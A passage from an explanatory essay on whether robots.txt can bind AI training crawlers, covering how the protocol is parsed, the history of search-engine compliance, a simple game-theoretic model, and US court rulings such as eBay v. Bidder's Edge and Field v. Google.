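# Can robots.txt bind AI training crawlers? What search-engine crawling shows about a voluntary standard

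## What does robots.txt ask of a crawler, and what could it mean for it to bind?

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website. The site's owner uses it to list the parts of the site that automated visitors should leave alone, and can set different rules for different visitors. The convention dates from 1994, and the large search engines have mostly followed it since, although nothing in it forces them to. Since 2023, many owners have also used the file to refuse companies that copy web pages in bulk to train AI models. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by August 2024, 35.7% of the world's 1,000 largest websites used the file to refuse GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The figure was 5% when OpenAI introduced GPTBot a year earlier.

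Whether such a refusal has any force depends partly on what the file does mechanically, which is less than many people suppose. The Robots Exclusion Protocol sets the rules for writing and reading the file. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the protocol as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Martijn Koster, who proposed the original convention, wrote the text with three Google employees (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*).

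### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and in bulk. It starts with a list of addresses, requests and stores the page at each one, and adds the links it finds to the list. Each request includes a line of text, called the user-agent header, that identifies the crawler. For OpenAI's training crawler, this line includes "GPTBot/1.4". GPTBot is the crawler's user-agent token, the name that robots.txt rules use to refer to it. Operators choose these names, and the protocol doesn't prevent anyone from using another operator's name. Google and OpenAI therefore publish their crawlers' network addresses so that site owners can check whether a request is authentic.

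A crawler is supposed to request /robots.txt before it fetches anything else from a host. The file covers only that host, so rules at example.com do not apply to shop.example.com, which needs its own copy.

The rules in the file are arranged in groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, followed by Allow and Disallow lines that each give a path, the part of an address after the host name. The crawler looks for the group that lists its token, ignoring case, and merges the groups if it finds several. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if that group is missing too, no rules apply. The crawler then compares every path in its group with the address it wants to fetch and follows the rule with the longest matching path. If an Allow and a Disallow rule match equally, Allow wins. If no path matches, the crawler may fetch the address.

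Suppose a small newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search, follows only the group that names it. It is therefore allowed to fetch everything outside /drafts/, including the whole archive. The newspaper's owner may not have intended this, but the asterisk group applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own.

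For GPTBot, two rules match the address /press/launch.html. "Disallow: /" matches one character and "Allow: /press/" matches seven. The longer match applies, so GPTBot may fetch the press release. Pages outside /press/ match only "Disallow: /", so GPTBot may not fetch them. A crawler that the file does not name, such as ExampleBot, uses the asterisk group. That group disallows /archive/ (nine characters) but allows /archive/free/ (fourteen), so within the archive ExampleBot may fetch only the pages under /archive/free/.

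| Address | Googlebot | GPTBot | ExampleBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /about.html | may fetch | should not | may fetch |
| /press/launch.html | may fetch | may fetch | may fetch |
| /drafts/budget.html | should not | should not | should not |
| /archive/1998.html | may fetch | should not | should not |
| /archive/free/1998.html | may fetch | should not | may fetch |

The fallback rule explains why Google's own robots.txt file repeats some of its bans. In November 2026 Google added a group that names 41 AI crawlers. *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that much of this group repeats bans already in the asterisk group, such as the one on search-result pages. Without the repetition, the file would have allowed those crawlers to access the search results, because a crawler with its own group doesn't follow the asterisk group. The main practical change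 was a ban on Google Maps pages.

RFC 9309 also covers what a crawler should do when its copy of the file is old or the file does not arrive. A crawler may keep a copy but should not rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to take effect. If the server returns an error code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing page, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the code is in the 500s, which signals a server fault, the crawler must treat the entire site as closed. If the fault lasts a long time (the standard gives 30 days as an example), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

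Under the protocol, an owner who publishes no robots.txt file has therefore allowed everything. So has an owner who refuses a crawler every file, including robots.txt, because the code for "forbidden", 403, is also in the 400s and leaves the crawler with no rules to follow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives owners a similar warning that blocking its network addresses may not be a lasting opt-out, because its crawlers then have trouble reading the file.

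### Why the server delivers the page anyway

Koster and colleagues state in their introduction that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". This is because a web server responds to each request by sending whatever it holds at the path named. Ordinary server software sends robots.txt like any other file, and does not parse it or check incoming requests against it. If ExampleBot requests /archive/1998.html from the newspaper, the server sends the page whether the crawler ignored robots.txt, misread it or never fetched it.

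RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, uses "MUST" for many requirements, including that a crawler obey the group of rules that matches its name. A crawler has to meet these requirements only if it is to conform to the standard. Adopting IETF standards is voluntary, and the IETF is not a government body, as Chang and He (2025) point out in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*.

Keeping a visitor out requires an access control, a technical barrier that can stop the request itself. Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote the RFC, explained the difference in remarks quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms Robots.txt Can’t Prevent Unauthorized Access*. A firewall or password check identifies the visitor, then allows or blocks the request. Robots.txt, in his words, "hands the decision of accessing a resource to the requestor". He compared it to the lane barriers at airports, which people respect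 even though everyone would like to push through them. Site owners who use the file to hide content can draw attention to it instead, because anyone can read the list of forbidden paths. Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing says search engines often come across sites that have tried this.

A server can also block specific crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of the defences open to artists and other site owners, describes the usual method. The owner writes a rule that recognises a crawler by its user-agent header or network address and returns a 403 error or a puzzle meant for humans. A rule that relies on the header works only if the header identifies the crawler accurately.

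### Search, training and fetching for a user

AI companies each run several crawlers, and a site owner may welcome one and want to refuse another. Search crawlers collect pages for an index that a search service uses to answer queries. Googlebot is the best known, and OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot and Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot do similar work for chatbots that search the web. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect pages to train models. Other developers rely on third parties such as Common Crawl, whose crawler is CCBot, so a site that refuses only the big companies' crawlers in robots.txt may still end up in training data.

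The separate names for OpenAI's search and training crawlers serve partly to record separate permissions. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both search and training.

A user-triggered fetcher requests a page in response to a user's action, such as asking a chatbot a question. Google says that its fetchers of this type "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the page. This is somewhat reasonable, since a person's web browser does not consult the file either. But company policies differ. Anthropic lets site owners use robots.txt to block its user-triggered fetcher, Claude-User. OpenAI says that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that, until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt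 governed. For owners who want to keep such fetchers out, Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends having the server return a 403 error.

Liu and colleagues note that text a chatbot fetches at a user's request could still end up in training data if the company trains on its conversation logs.

Some tokens have no program behind them. The most important is Google-Extended, which Google introduced in September 2023. Googlebot or another Google crawler fetches the page under its usual name, and Google then checks the rules for Google-Extended to decide what it may do with the copy. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the token covers two uses: training future Gemini models, and grounding, which means retrieving web pages when a user asks a question so that the answer can be based on them. The grounding part applies to the Gemini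 apps and to Vertex AI, Google's service for developers, but not to the AI-written answers in Google Search. Blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in the search results.

A site owner who disallows GPTBot in robots.txt can check the server logs to see whether it still visits. Disallowing Google-Extended doesn't change Google's visits, so the owner has to rely on what Google says it does with the copies.

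The token also stretches the format beyond its original purpose. RFC 9309 is about fetching, and Google said in an October 2026 video that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes*. A control token uses crawling syntax to express a preference about use. So does the shared "no AI training" token that four large AI companies backed later that month, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

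### A posted request and a contract

Many websites also publish terms of use, which are contract conditions for visitors and may forbid automated copying. Unlike robots.txt, these terms are written for human readers, including lawyers. They can include conditions that a list of paths can't express, such as allowing a visitor to read an article but not to train a model on it.

A posted request becomes a contract only if a second party accepts it. Chang and He list the elements that common-law courts look for: an offer, acceptance, something of value given in return, an intention to be legally bound, and terms certain enough to apply. Acceptance is an obvious difficulty because a crawler doesn't click "I agree," as a person would to accept, and it may never load the page that holds the terms.

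In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a US appeals court held that someone who takes a benefit while knowing the conditions attached to it has accepted those conditions, even without clicking to agree. Chang and He extend this reasoning to robots.txt, arguing that the file is an offer, which an operator accepts by sending a crawler to read it and then collect the pages. They think this more likely than not creates a contract, though they grant that only litigation would settle the question. One difficulty is that a Disallow line is a request to stay away, not an offer of the page on conditions, so an operator who takes the page anyway looks more like they are rejecting the arrangement than agreeing to it.

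A few site owners have tried to put conditions of use in robots.txt itself. The New York Times, for example, lists prohibited uses in comment lines, which begin with a # sign. Crawlers skip comments when they parse the file, so only a person who opens it will see the conditions.

### Three ways a rule can bind

People who disagree about whether robots.txt is "binding" often mean different things by the word. It has at least three senses, and a rule may be binding in one but not the others.

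Even without a promise or statute, a rule can bind if breaking it has bad consequences for whoever breaks it. If an operator ignores refusals, sites may start to return a 403 error, or owners who used to welcome its crawler may stop doing so. How much this deters the operator depends on what it needs from the sites it visits and on whether their owners can detect the breach. Owners mostly cannot detect one when the refusal applies to a token such as Google-Extended.

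An operator may also have agreed to follow robots.txt. Public commitments are much more common than contracts, the strict form of agreement. Google states in its documentation that its common crawlers "always respect robots.txt rules for automatic crawls". OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately where the file disallows access, and Anthropic makes a similar commitment for its own bots. These statements are evidence of what a company intends to do, and site owners can publicly hold it to them. The company can also rewrite them, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT-User. Whether a court would enforce the old wording is a separate question.

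Finally, the law may attach consequences to a breach, whether or not the operator agreed to comply. A copyright statute could make otherwise lawful copying an infringement once the owner has refused it in a set form, and a line in robots.txt might count as that form. A regulator can act more directly. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* describes how the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google in June 2026 concerning opt-out controls for publishers. For its AI search features, Google introduced a switch in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, rather than a new line in robots.txt, so a legal duty to respect an owner's refusal need not depend on the file.

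The three can reinforce one another. A fine makes it more expensive to ignore a rule, and a published promise may give a court something to enforce. But one can apply without the others, and the clearest example is a crawler that hides its name. Its operator has promised nothing and risks little damage to its reputation. The law may well apply to it, but the site owner would first have to find out whom to sue.

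## Why did search engines obey a rule that nobody enforced?

Robots.txt began as a response to overloaded servers. In 1993 and 1994, some crawlers, then usually called robots, swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others set off scripts that performed an action, such as recording a vote, each time a page loaded. Martijn Koster, who worked at the British company Nexor, ran a server that robots often visited. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked operators to name their robots, give an email address, wait between requests and share their results.

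On 25 February 1994, Koster proposed a standard on www-talk, a mailing list for the web's developers. His message, *Important* (Koster, 1994), said the standard needed no changes to servers, browsers or protocols, and called it "a partial solution". He asked readers not to reopen the debate about whether robots were good or bad, and said the major robot writers already supported the plan.

Members of a separate mailing list about robots settled the details. They also shortened the file's name from RobotsNotWanted.txt, according to The Verge's history of the file, reposted on another list as *Robots.txt*. By 30 June 1994 most robot authors had agreed on a text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). Its opening lines describe the standard as "not enforced by anybody" and give no guarantee that every robot will use it. Three days later, Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*,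 told www-talk that most robots in operation already used the file or would support it soon. Early compliance was probably easier to obtain because the people the rule restrained had helped write it.

The formal standard took another 28 years. Koster's *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996) recommended that a recognised standards body publish any future version, but opposed most of the proposed extensions because they would make the file harder to write and read. Meanwhile, search engines added their own commands. According to Bruce Clay's *Robots.txt Summit*, Dan Crow of Google said at a 2007 meeting that everyone used the protocol, but in different versions. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) gave the same problem as a reason to write the rules down properly. A draft followed that July and became RFC 9309 three years later.

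### What made obeying worthwhile

Much of what robots.txt excluded was useless to a search engine. Koster's example file lists an "infinite URL space", where each page links to another page one level further down. A robot that ignored the exclusion could keep fetching worthless pages forever. Later, many owners excluded print versions of articles and pages of search results, which duplicated material elsewhere on the site. Obeying these requests saved work for both the search engine and the site.

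Obeying other requests made a search engine less useful, because they covered pages that people might want to find. The usual explanation for obeying them is an exchange, which Nielsen (2024) describes in *The text file that runs the internet* by quoting The Verge: sites let search engines copy their pages, and the search engines sent people back. Josh Cohen, a Google product manager, wrote in *Same Protocol, More Options for News Publishers* (December 2009) that Google News sent publishers about a billion clicks a month. He was answering publishers' complaints, so he had a reason to quote a large number, and a count of clicks does not show how much those clicks earned. But this traffic does explain why most owners wanted to stay in the index, and why a search engine had an interest in keeping them content.

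Early operators were also few enough to keep track of. Abzug (1996), in a post to a web mailing list, counted "dozens of publicly announced robots". Koster kept a public register, The Web Robots Pages' *The Web Robots Database*, which gave contact details and noted whether each robot honoured robots.txt. A separate list covered robots whose operators had not come forward, including one described as "rapid fire".

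Peers criticized people who planned careless crawls. When Nick Arnett told www-talk in October 1994 that his spider would hit servers "fairly hard", Fielding (1994), in *Full-text indexing for WWW conference avail*, called the plan "just plain irresponsible". An hour later Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*, pointed Arnett to Koster's guidelines and warned that ignoring them would not please "the net.folk". Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, wrote that the standard was voluntary but that there was "considerable public pressure for robots to comply".

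This pressure worked only if someone noticed a breach. A site's server log records each request with its network address and, usually, the name the crawler gives. In *The Web Robots FAQ*, Koster advised administrators to look for visitors that fetched many documents in a short time, trace the address and email whoever was responsible. A search engine also leaves public evidence, since anyone can search for a page that should not be there. In *The googlebot monopoly*, Luu searched Bing for a phrase found only on the Bell Labs site, whose robots.txt excluded Microsoft's newer crawler, bingbot, and the page appeared. From outside Microsoft, Luu could not tell whether bingbot was following the rules for its predecessor, msnbot, or whether msnbot was still running.

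Mistakes were also fairly easy to undo. Search engines revisit pages to keep their indexes current, and Koster noted in 1995 that this let them find and remove dead links automatically. An owner who objected to a listing could therefore hope it would be removed, although the search engine had already copied the page.

Finally, owners could shut a crawler out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) summarises two studies from the search era. Sun and colleagues studied more than 7,500 websites and found that owners gave more access to the crawlers of search engines with larger market shares. Kolay and colleagues studied 2.2 million robots.txt files and found that some restricted particular crawlers, but the top two search engines generally had equal access. These findings fit the idea that owners favoured crawlers that brought them visitors, although some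 may simply have listed the names they knew.

A ban in robots.txt is a strange punishment, however, because it affects only crawlers that obey the file. Luu found it fairly common for sites to ban everything except Googlebot. Such a ban hurts a small competitor that follows the rules, but to punish a crawler that ignores the file, a site has to block it on the server.

### When does ignoring the file pay?

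A simple repeated game, with illustrative numbers, shows how these conditions work together. Each month, a crawler's operator chooses whether to obey a site's robots.txt. Obeying earns the operator 10 points from the pages it may list. Ignoring the file earns 14, because the operator gets the forbidden pages as well. If the site's owner notices, they block the crawler permanently starting the next month, and the operator earns nothing more from the site. The operator values next month's points at 90% of this month's.

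An operator that always obeys earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 100. For an operator that ignores the file, let *p* be the chance each month that the owner notices and blocks the crawler. The total, *V*, is 14 points now plus the discounted value of continuing if the crawler escapes:

*V* = 14 + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) × *V*, so *V* = 14 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*))

| Monthly chance of a block | Total from ignoring the file | Total from obeying |
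|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 |
| 10% | 74 | 100 |
| 4.4% | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 119 | 100 |
| 0% | 140 | 100 |

Ignoring the file becomes worthwhile once the monthly chance of a block falls below about 4.4%. The threshold is this low because the operator would lose so much from a permanent block that even a small monthly risk of one outweighs a gain of 4 points.

The threshold depends on the operator's situation. If the forbidden pages are worth an extra 10 points instead of 4, the chance of a block must be at least 11% to deter the operator. If the gain is still 4 but the operator values next month half as much as this month, perhaps because the business may not last, the chance must be at least 40%. An operator that wants a single copy and will never return has nothing to lose from a later block, which is one reason collecting AI training data can differ from search.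 If the forbidden pages are worthless, as with Koster's infinite URL space, the operator obeys without any threat.

The game assumes that the owner will block the crawler, but blocking may hurt the owner too. Suppose that visitors from a search engine are worth 5 points a month to the owner, and that unwanted crawling does 3 points of damage. Blocking the search engine would then leave the owner 2 points a month worse off. A temporary block would be worthwhile if it made the operator obey again. Three months without visitors, followed by permanent compliance, are worth about 36 points to the owner (with the same discounting), compared with 20 from putting up with the damage. But one small site can't expect to change a large search engine's conduct by blocking it. The threat to block is much more believable against a crawler that sends no visitors. Public complaints probably restrained the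 large search engines more than the threat of blocking did, because complaining takes an owner little effort.

### Crawlers that did not comply

The game predicts poor compliance among operators that are hard to identify or have little to lose, and there were early signs of this. Koster's guidelines describe a robot that fetched the same sequence of about 100 documents three times in four days, from a machine whose operator he could not trace. Another operator deliberately went around the barriers Koster had put up. A third robot, run from a computer at Imperial College London, gave no name or contact address, but Koster later added that it had "since improved".

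Smaller operators were less reliable. Intoli's *Analyzing One Million robots.txt Files* calls it common knowledge among site owners that small scrapers seldom respect the file. This is an impression rather than a measurement, though Chang and He observe the same of smaller or malicious bots.

Large companies also adjusted the rules to suit themselves. Intoli reports that in January 2017 Apple said its crawler, Applebot, would fetch anything that a site allowed Googlebot to fetch, unless the file named Applebot. This let Apple skip the asterisk group and gain the access that many owners reserved for Google, without having to persuade each owner. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports an experiment in which even search-engine crawlers, as a group, complied only partly.

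### The Internet Archive changes its policy

The Internet Archive is a harder case for the theory because it was well known, easy to contact and open about what it was doing. It is a non-profit digital library whose Wayback Machine shows saved copies of web pages. It used to apply robots.txt both when it collected pages and when it displayed them, so a site could hide copies that were years old by adding a new rule.

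The Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017) explains why the organisation wanted to stop obeying robots.txt. It aimed to save complete pages, including the duplicates and large files that owners told search engines to skip. Also, when a site closed and a company took over its expired domain, the new owner might post a robots.txt file that blocked everything, which made the old site disappear from the Wayback Machine. The Archive received complaints about this almost daily. One reader commented below the announcement that a cybersquatter's file had cut him off from his own former website.

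The Archive had stopped following robots.txt on US government and military sites a few months earlier, and planned to do the same more widely. Site owners could still email to ask for removal. The Archive said the first change had "not caused problems", but this was a fairly easy test, because public bodies have less reason than private owners to object to a permanent copy of what they publish.

The Archive had more to gain than a search engine from the pages that owners excluded, and less to fear from the owners' reaction. Still, one commenter warned that people would find other ways to block the Archive, and another asked how to keep his site temporary, as he had intended. inkdroid (2017), a blog about web archives, predicted an arms race. It argued that robots.txt at least made refusals public, whereas blocking by network address would move them into hidden parts of the web's infrastructure.

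The Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, later gave a broader reason for distrusting the file. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025), he wrote that the system worked voluntarily "for a while", but that many files stopped reflecting what the site's owner wanted. Technical staff would add a ban to deal with a temporary fault and never remove it. He described a deputy librarian of Congress who repeatedly tried and failed to lift a ban on crawling public-domain material on the Library's website. A crawler that follows such a file obeys a server administrator, who may not speak for the institution. Koster had seen a version of this problem in 1996, when he called the need for administrative access to the file its "most painful operational problem".

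Kahle runs an organisation that benefits from weaker refusals, but his example still counts against treating every Disallow line as the owner's considered decision. The Archive's email policy has its own drawback, because owners have to know that the Archive is copying their pages and contact it themselves, whereas robots.txt let them refuse many crawlers at once, in advance.

### The publishers' alternative

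News publishers had the opposite complaint, that robots.txt let them say too little. In September 2006, the week Belgian newspapers won a court case against Google, Search Engine Watch reported that four publishers' associations had announced plans for a new system, the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). They released it in New York on 29 November 2007.

ACAP added commands to the existing robots.txt file. Some let a site give separate permissions for fetching a page and listing it in search results. Koster had noticed in 1996 that owners used Disallow for both purposes. Others set how long a search engine could keep a copy and whether it could display the page in full, as a short extract or as a thumbnail image. ACAP also asked owners to state what they allowed, while search engines assumed that anything not forbidden was open.

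Search Engine Land's *ACAP Launches, Robots.txt 2.0 For Blocking Search Engines?* reported that none of the major search engines supported ACAP. Only Exalead, a smaller French company that had helped to test the new commands, acted on them. A site owner who relied on ACAP alone would not have blocked Google, Yahoo or Microsoft.

Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council told the Associated Press, in *News Web sites seek more search control*, that the publishers would first persuade sites to adopt ACAP, and that search engines would follow once enough had done so. But a site gained nothing from commands that no major crawler read. Search Engine Roundtable's *Will Webmasters Adopt The New Robots.txt Proposal (Automated Content Access Protocol)?* (2007) asked why anyone should adopt ACAP before the search engines did. By March 2008, Times Online was the only publisher using ACAP,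 according to Journalism.co.uk's *Google rejects adoption of ACAP standard*.

Google gave several reasons for not adopting ACAP. Its European head of media partnerships, Rob Jonas, said robots.txt already did what most publishers needed. A year later, in remarks quoted in Scoop's *Online Publishing Debate Underpins Need for ACAP*, Cohen said that ACAP served only a "small minority of content owners" and had major technical problems. His point about the small minority was reasonable, since news publishers had designed ACAP and Google also had to deal with shops, blogs and other sites. But ACAP would also have let publishers limit Google's extracts and stored copies, which were part of its product. ACAP's chairman, Gavin O'Reilly, saw the dispute as one about rights, and in *Gavin O'Reilly responds to Google's rejection of ACAP* he called on the company to acknowledge "the right of content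 owners to determine how their content is used".

The search engines kept control of the format throughout. In June 2008 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft published details of the robots.txt commands they all supported, which Search Engine Land's *Yahoo!, Google, Microsoft Clarify Robots.txt Support* described as a joint stand behind the existing system and not a new standard. In July 2009, after European publishers declared that they no longer wished to give away property without permission, Cohen (2009), in *Working with News Publishers*, replied, "We agree, and that's how things stand today." In his view, publishers had already given permission by leaving their sites open. In a longer extract from the same post, in Odmark (2009), *Working with news publishers*, Cohen refers to "whatever technical standards we introduce" and promises that they will work for the whole web.

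When ACAP was launched, Danny Sullivan, the editor of Search Engine Land, had written that nobody was officially in charge of robots.txt, so whatever the search engines decided to support effectively became "law". Any site owner can write a new command, but it has no effect until a crawler's operator programs the crawler to follow it. The publishers could still leave Google altogether, which Cohen said was easy to do, but they would have lost the visitors he was counting.

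Search engines largely controlled the content of the rule they obeyed for so long. They obeyed requests to stay away from pages, and usually lost little by doing so, but they declined to support commands that would have restricted what they did with the copies. When Koster and colleagues turned the convention into a formal standard, it still covered only access to pages, not the use of copies.

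## How did courts treat robots.txt in search-engine cases?

Judges have rarely had to decide what robots.txt means in law. In his blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, law professor Eric Goldman reports that he searched Westlaw, a large database of court decisions, for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion" in December 2025 and found 17 results.

In seven disputes over search engines and similar services, decided before AI training became the main concern, courts mostly treated robots.txt, or a related tag, as evidence of what a site owner had allowed or what a crawler's operator knew. In five of them, the site had posted no refusal, and the parties argued about whether its silence amounted to permission. In the other two, the site had refused, but neither court held that ignoring the refusal was unlawful in itself. Five of the seven disputes were American, and all five were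 decided by trial courts, so other courts may follow those rulings but need not.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge: a notice to keep out

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay, and its crawler sent eBay roughly 100,000 requests a day. eBay used what the court called "robot exclusion headers" to notify automated visitors that it did not permit unauthorised robots.

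In April 1999 eBay allowed Bidder's Edge to crawl its site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search the site only when a shopper asked for something, which would put less load on eBay's servers, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in advance to make its own searches faster. The talks failed. Bidder's Edge stopped crawling when eBay asked it to, but announced in November that it was listing eBay auctions again. eBay then sent a letter calling the crawling a trespass and blocked 169 network addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other organisations' computers.

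eBay sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. It gave nine legal grounds, and most of its papers concerned the alleged misuse of its trademark and its listings. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the request on one ground only, trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. It found that eBay would probably win on this claim, and barred Bidder's Edge from using a crawler to copy eBay's auction database without written permission.

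The court rejected Bidder's Edge's argument that nobody can trespass on a website that is open to the public. It said that eBay's servers were private property, which the public could use only on eBay's conditions, and that eBay "explicitly notifies automated visitors that their access is not permitted".

Of the seven rulings, eBay v. Bidder's Edge comes closest to enforcing a robots.txt refusal, but the file was only one of several warnings. eBay had also telephoned and written to Bidder's Edge and blocked its IP addresses, and the court treated the company's use of other computers to reach the site as a deliberate attempt to evade those blocks. The ruling therefore leaves open whether robots.txt alone would have been enough. It also shows that a clear warning can matter even without a contract. In a footnote, the court said that because eBay had expressly told Bidder's Edge to stop, it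 made no difference whether the company had ever accepted the user agreement that banned robots.

The court also counted it against Bidder's Edge that Yahoo, Google, Excite and AltaVista appeared to respect the exclusion standard. Bidder's Edge replied that they could not be respecting it, because eBay pages turned up in their search results. The court was not persuaded, since a search engine could have obtained eBay's consent or listed only the pages that robots.txt left open. One of Bidder's Edge's founders had also discussed the standard by email in 1997, which made it hard for the company to claim ignorance.

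The decision is weakest on harm. By eBay's own figures, the crawler accounted for at most 1.53% of the requests it received, and eBay could not connect the crawling to any breakdown. The court held that using even a small part of the servers' capacity was enough, and worried that other companies would do the same if Bidder's Edge could continue. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court said that this kind of trespass claim requires damage to a computer system or interference with how it works. Such a claim is therefore hard to win in California against a crawler that ignores robots.txt but does not slow the server.

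The order also dealt only with how Bidder's Edge collected the listings. The company could still use information it obtained from eBay without a crawler.

### Healthcare Advocates v. Harding: a file that another system enforced

In June 2003 Healthcare Advocates, a patient-advocacy organisation, sued a competitor. The competitor's law firm, Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey, used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to see what the organisation had previously published on its website. A day or two before the first of these searches, Healthcare Advocates had added a robots.txt file to its site.

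Under the Archive's policy at the time, the new file should have hidden the old pages from the public. But two of the Archive's servers malfunctioned and delivered some of the pages anyway. The law firm's staff printed them, and Healthcare Advocates sued the firm for what it called hacking.

The main claim in *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007) relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania decided that robots.txt was such a measure in this case, because the file kept the public away from the archived pages when the Internet Archive's system worked properly, and only the site's owner could remove the file. However, the court warned that its decision "should not be interpreted as a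 finding that a robots.txt file universally qualifies".

The claim still failed, because the firm had not circumvented anything. Its staff had used an ordinary web browser, and the servers had responded as if the file did not exist. In the court's words, "there was no lock to pick". The staff had seen messages saying the owner had blocked some of the pages, so they had reason to think it objected to the others too. The court held that this did not matter, because acting without permission is different from circumventing a barrier.

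The first part of the decision depends on an unusual arrangement in which the Archive's software checked the robots.txt file and then withheld the page, so the reader could not choose to ignore the file. In ordinary crawling, whoever runs the crawler decides whether to obey it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York relied on this difference in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), when the publisher Ziff Davis cited the earlier decision against OpenAI.

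Healthcare Advocates also lost a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion, which was later at issue in crawling disputes such as *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The court wrote that the law firm had benefited from a fault, but that "getting lucky is not equivalent to exceeding authorized access". Healthcare Advocates had originally sued the Internet Archive too, but the two sides agreed to end that part of the case in 2006, so the court never decided whether the Archive owed a site owner anything for failing to apply a robots.txt file it had said it would apply.

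### Field v. Google: silence as permission

Blake Field, a writer and lawyer in Nevada, wrote 51 works over three days in January 2004. He registered them for copyright and published them on his website, where anyone could read them for free. His robots.txt file allowed all crawlers to visit the site. When Google listed his pages, it included its usual "Cached" links, which opened the copy Google had stored on its last visit. Field sued over those links and asked for $2.55 million, or $50,000 per work.

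The dispute centered on a no-archive tag, an instruction in the code of a web page. Unlike a Disallow line in robots.txt, the tag lets a search engine fetch and list the page but asks it not to offer its stored copy to the public. The tag therefore limits how the search engine uses the page, and it worked because Google had chosen to support it.

Field admitted knowing that Google would show cached links unless he told it not to, that the tag would prevent them, and that Google would take a missing tag as permission. He left the tag out on purpose. In *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada concluded that he had given Google an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct. The court said that silence could be enough where the owner knows of the use and encourages it.

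The same facts supported a second defence, called estoppel, which prevents people from suing over conduct they led the other side to think was acceptable. Field stayed silent and knew how Google would understand his silence. Google did not know he objected, and would have removed the links if he had asked. When it learned of the lawsuit, it removed the links for his whole site before he formally delivered the complaint.

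The court also found that the cached links were fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. Cached links let people read a page when the original site was down, compare it with a later version and see where their search terms appeared. Google labelled each copy as a snapshot and linked to the original. Field had never earned anything from the works, and the court saw no sign of a market in which search engines would pay to show cached copies.

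On this last point, the court relied on the fact that the owners of billions of pages allowed cached links although they could have prevented them in seconds. It took this as evidence that they would not demand payment. That inference is reasonable for Disney and ESPN, two of the publishers the court named, but weaker for small sites, many of whose owners had probably never heard of the tag that blocks cached links.

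Google's practice of honouring refusals again helped its fair use defence. The court treated good faith as an additional consideration and noted that Google followed standard instructions, explained them on its website and removed cached links on request. It found that Field, by contrast, had set out to "manufacture a claim" and make money from it.

His scheme makes *Field* an easy case, and the result did not depend on the implied licence. The court also held that Google had not directly infringed, because the user made the copy by clicking on the link. Another part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects temporary storage by online services, ruled out damages as well. Field never complained about the copy Googlebot made on its first visit, so the court did not have to decide whether crawling itself required permission.

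The court in *Field* found that an owner who knew about a particular use, and knew how to stop it, had allowed it by doing nothing. The Association of Research Libraries (2007) saw the decision as support for libraries that wanted to archive websites, and advised that the defences would be strongest for sites without a no-archive tag. Chang and He go further, arguing that *Field* implicitly requires owners to post a robots.txt exclusion if they want to avoid granting a licence. That doesn't follow from the ruling, because the court did not consider an owner who knew nothing about the use, or one who had objected in some other way.

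### Parker v. Yahoo: permission that can end

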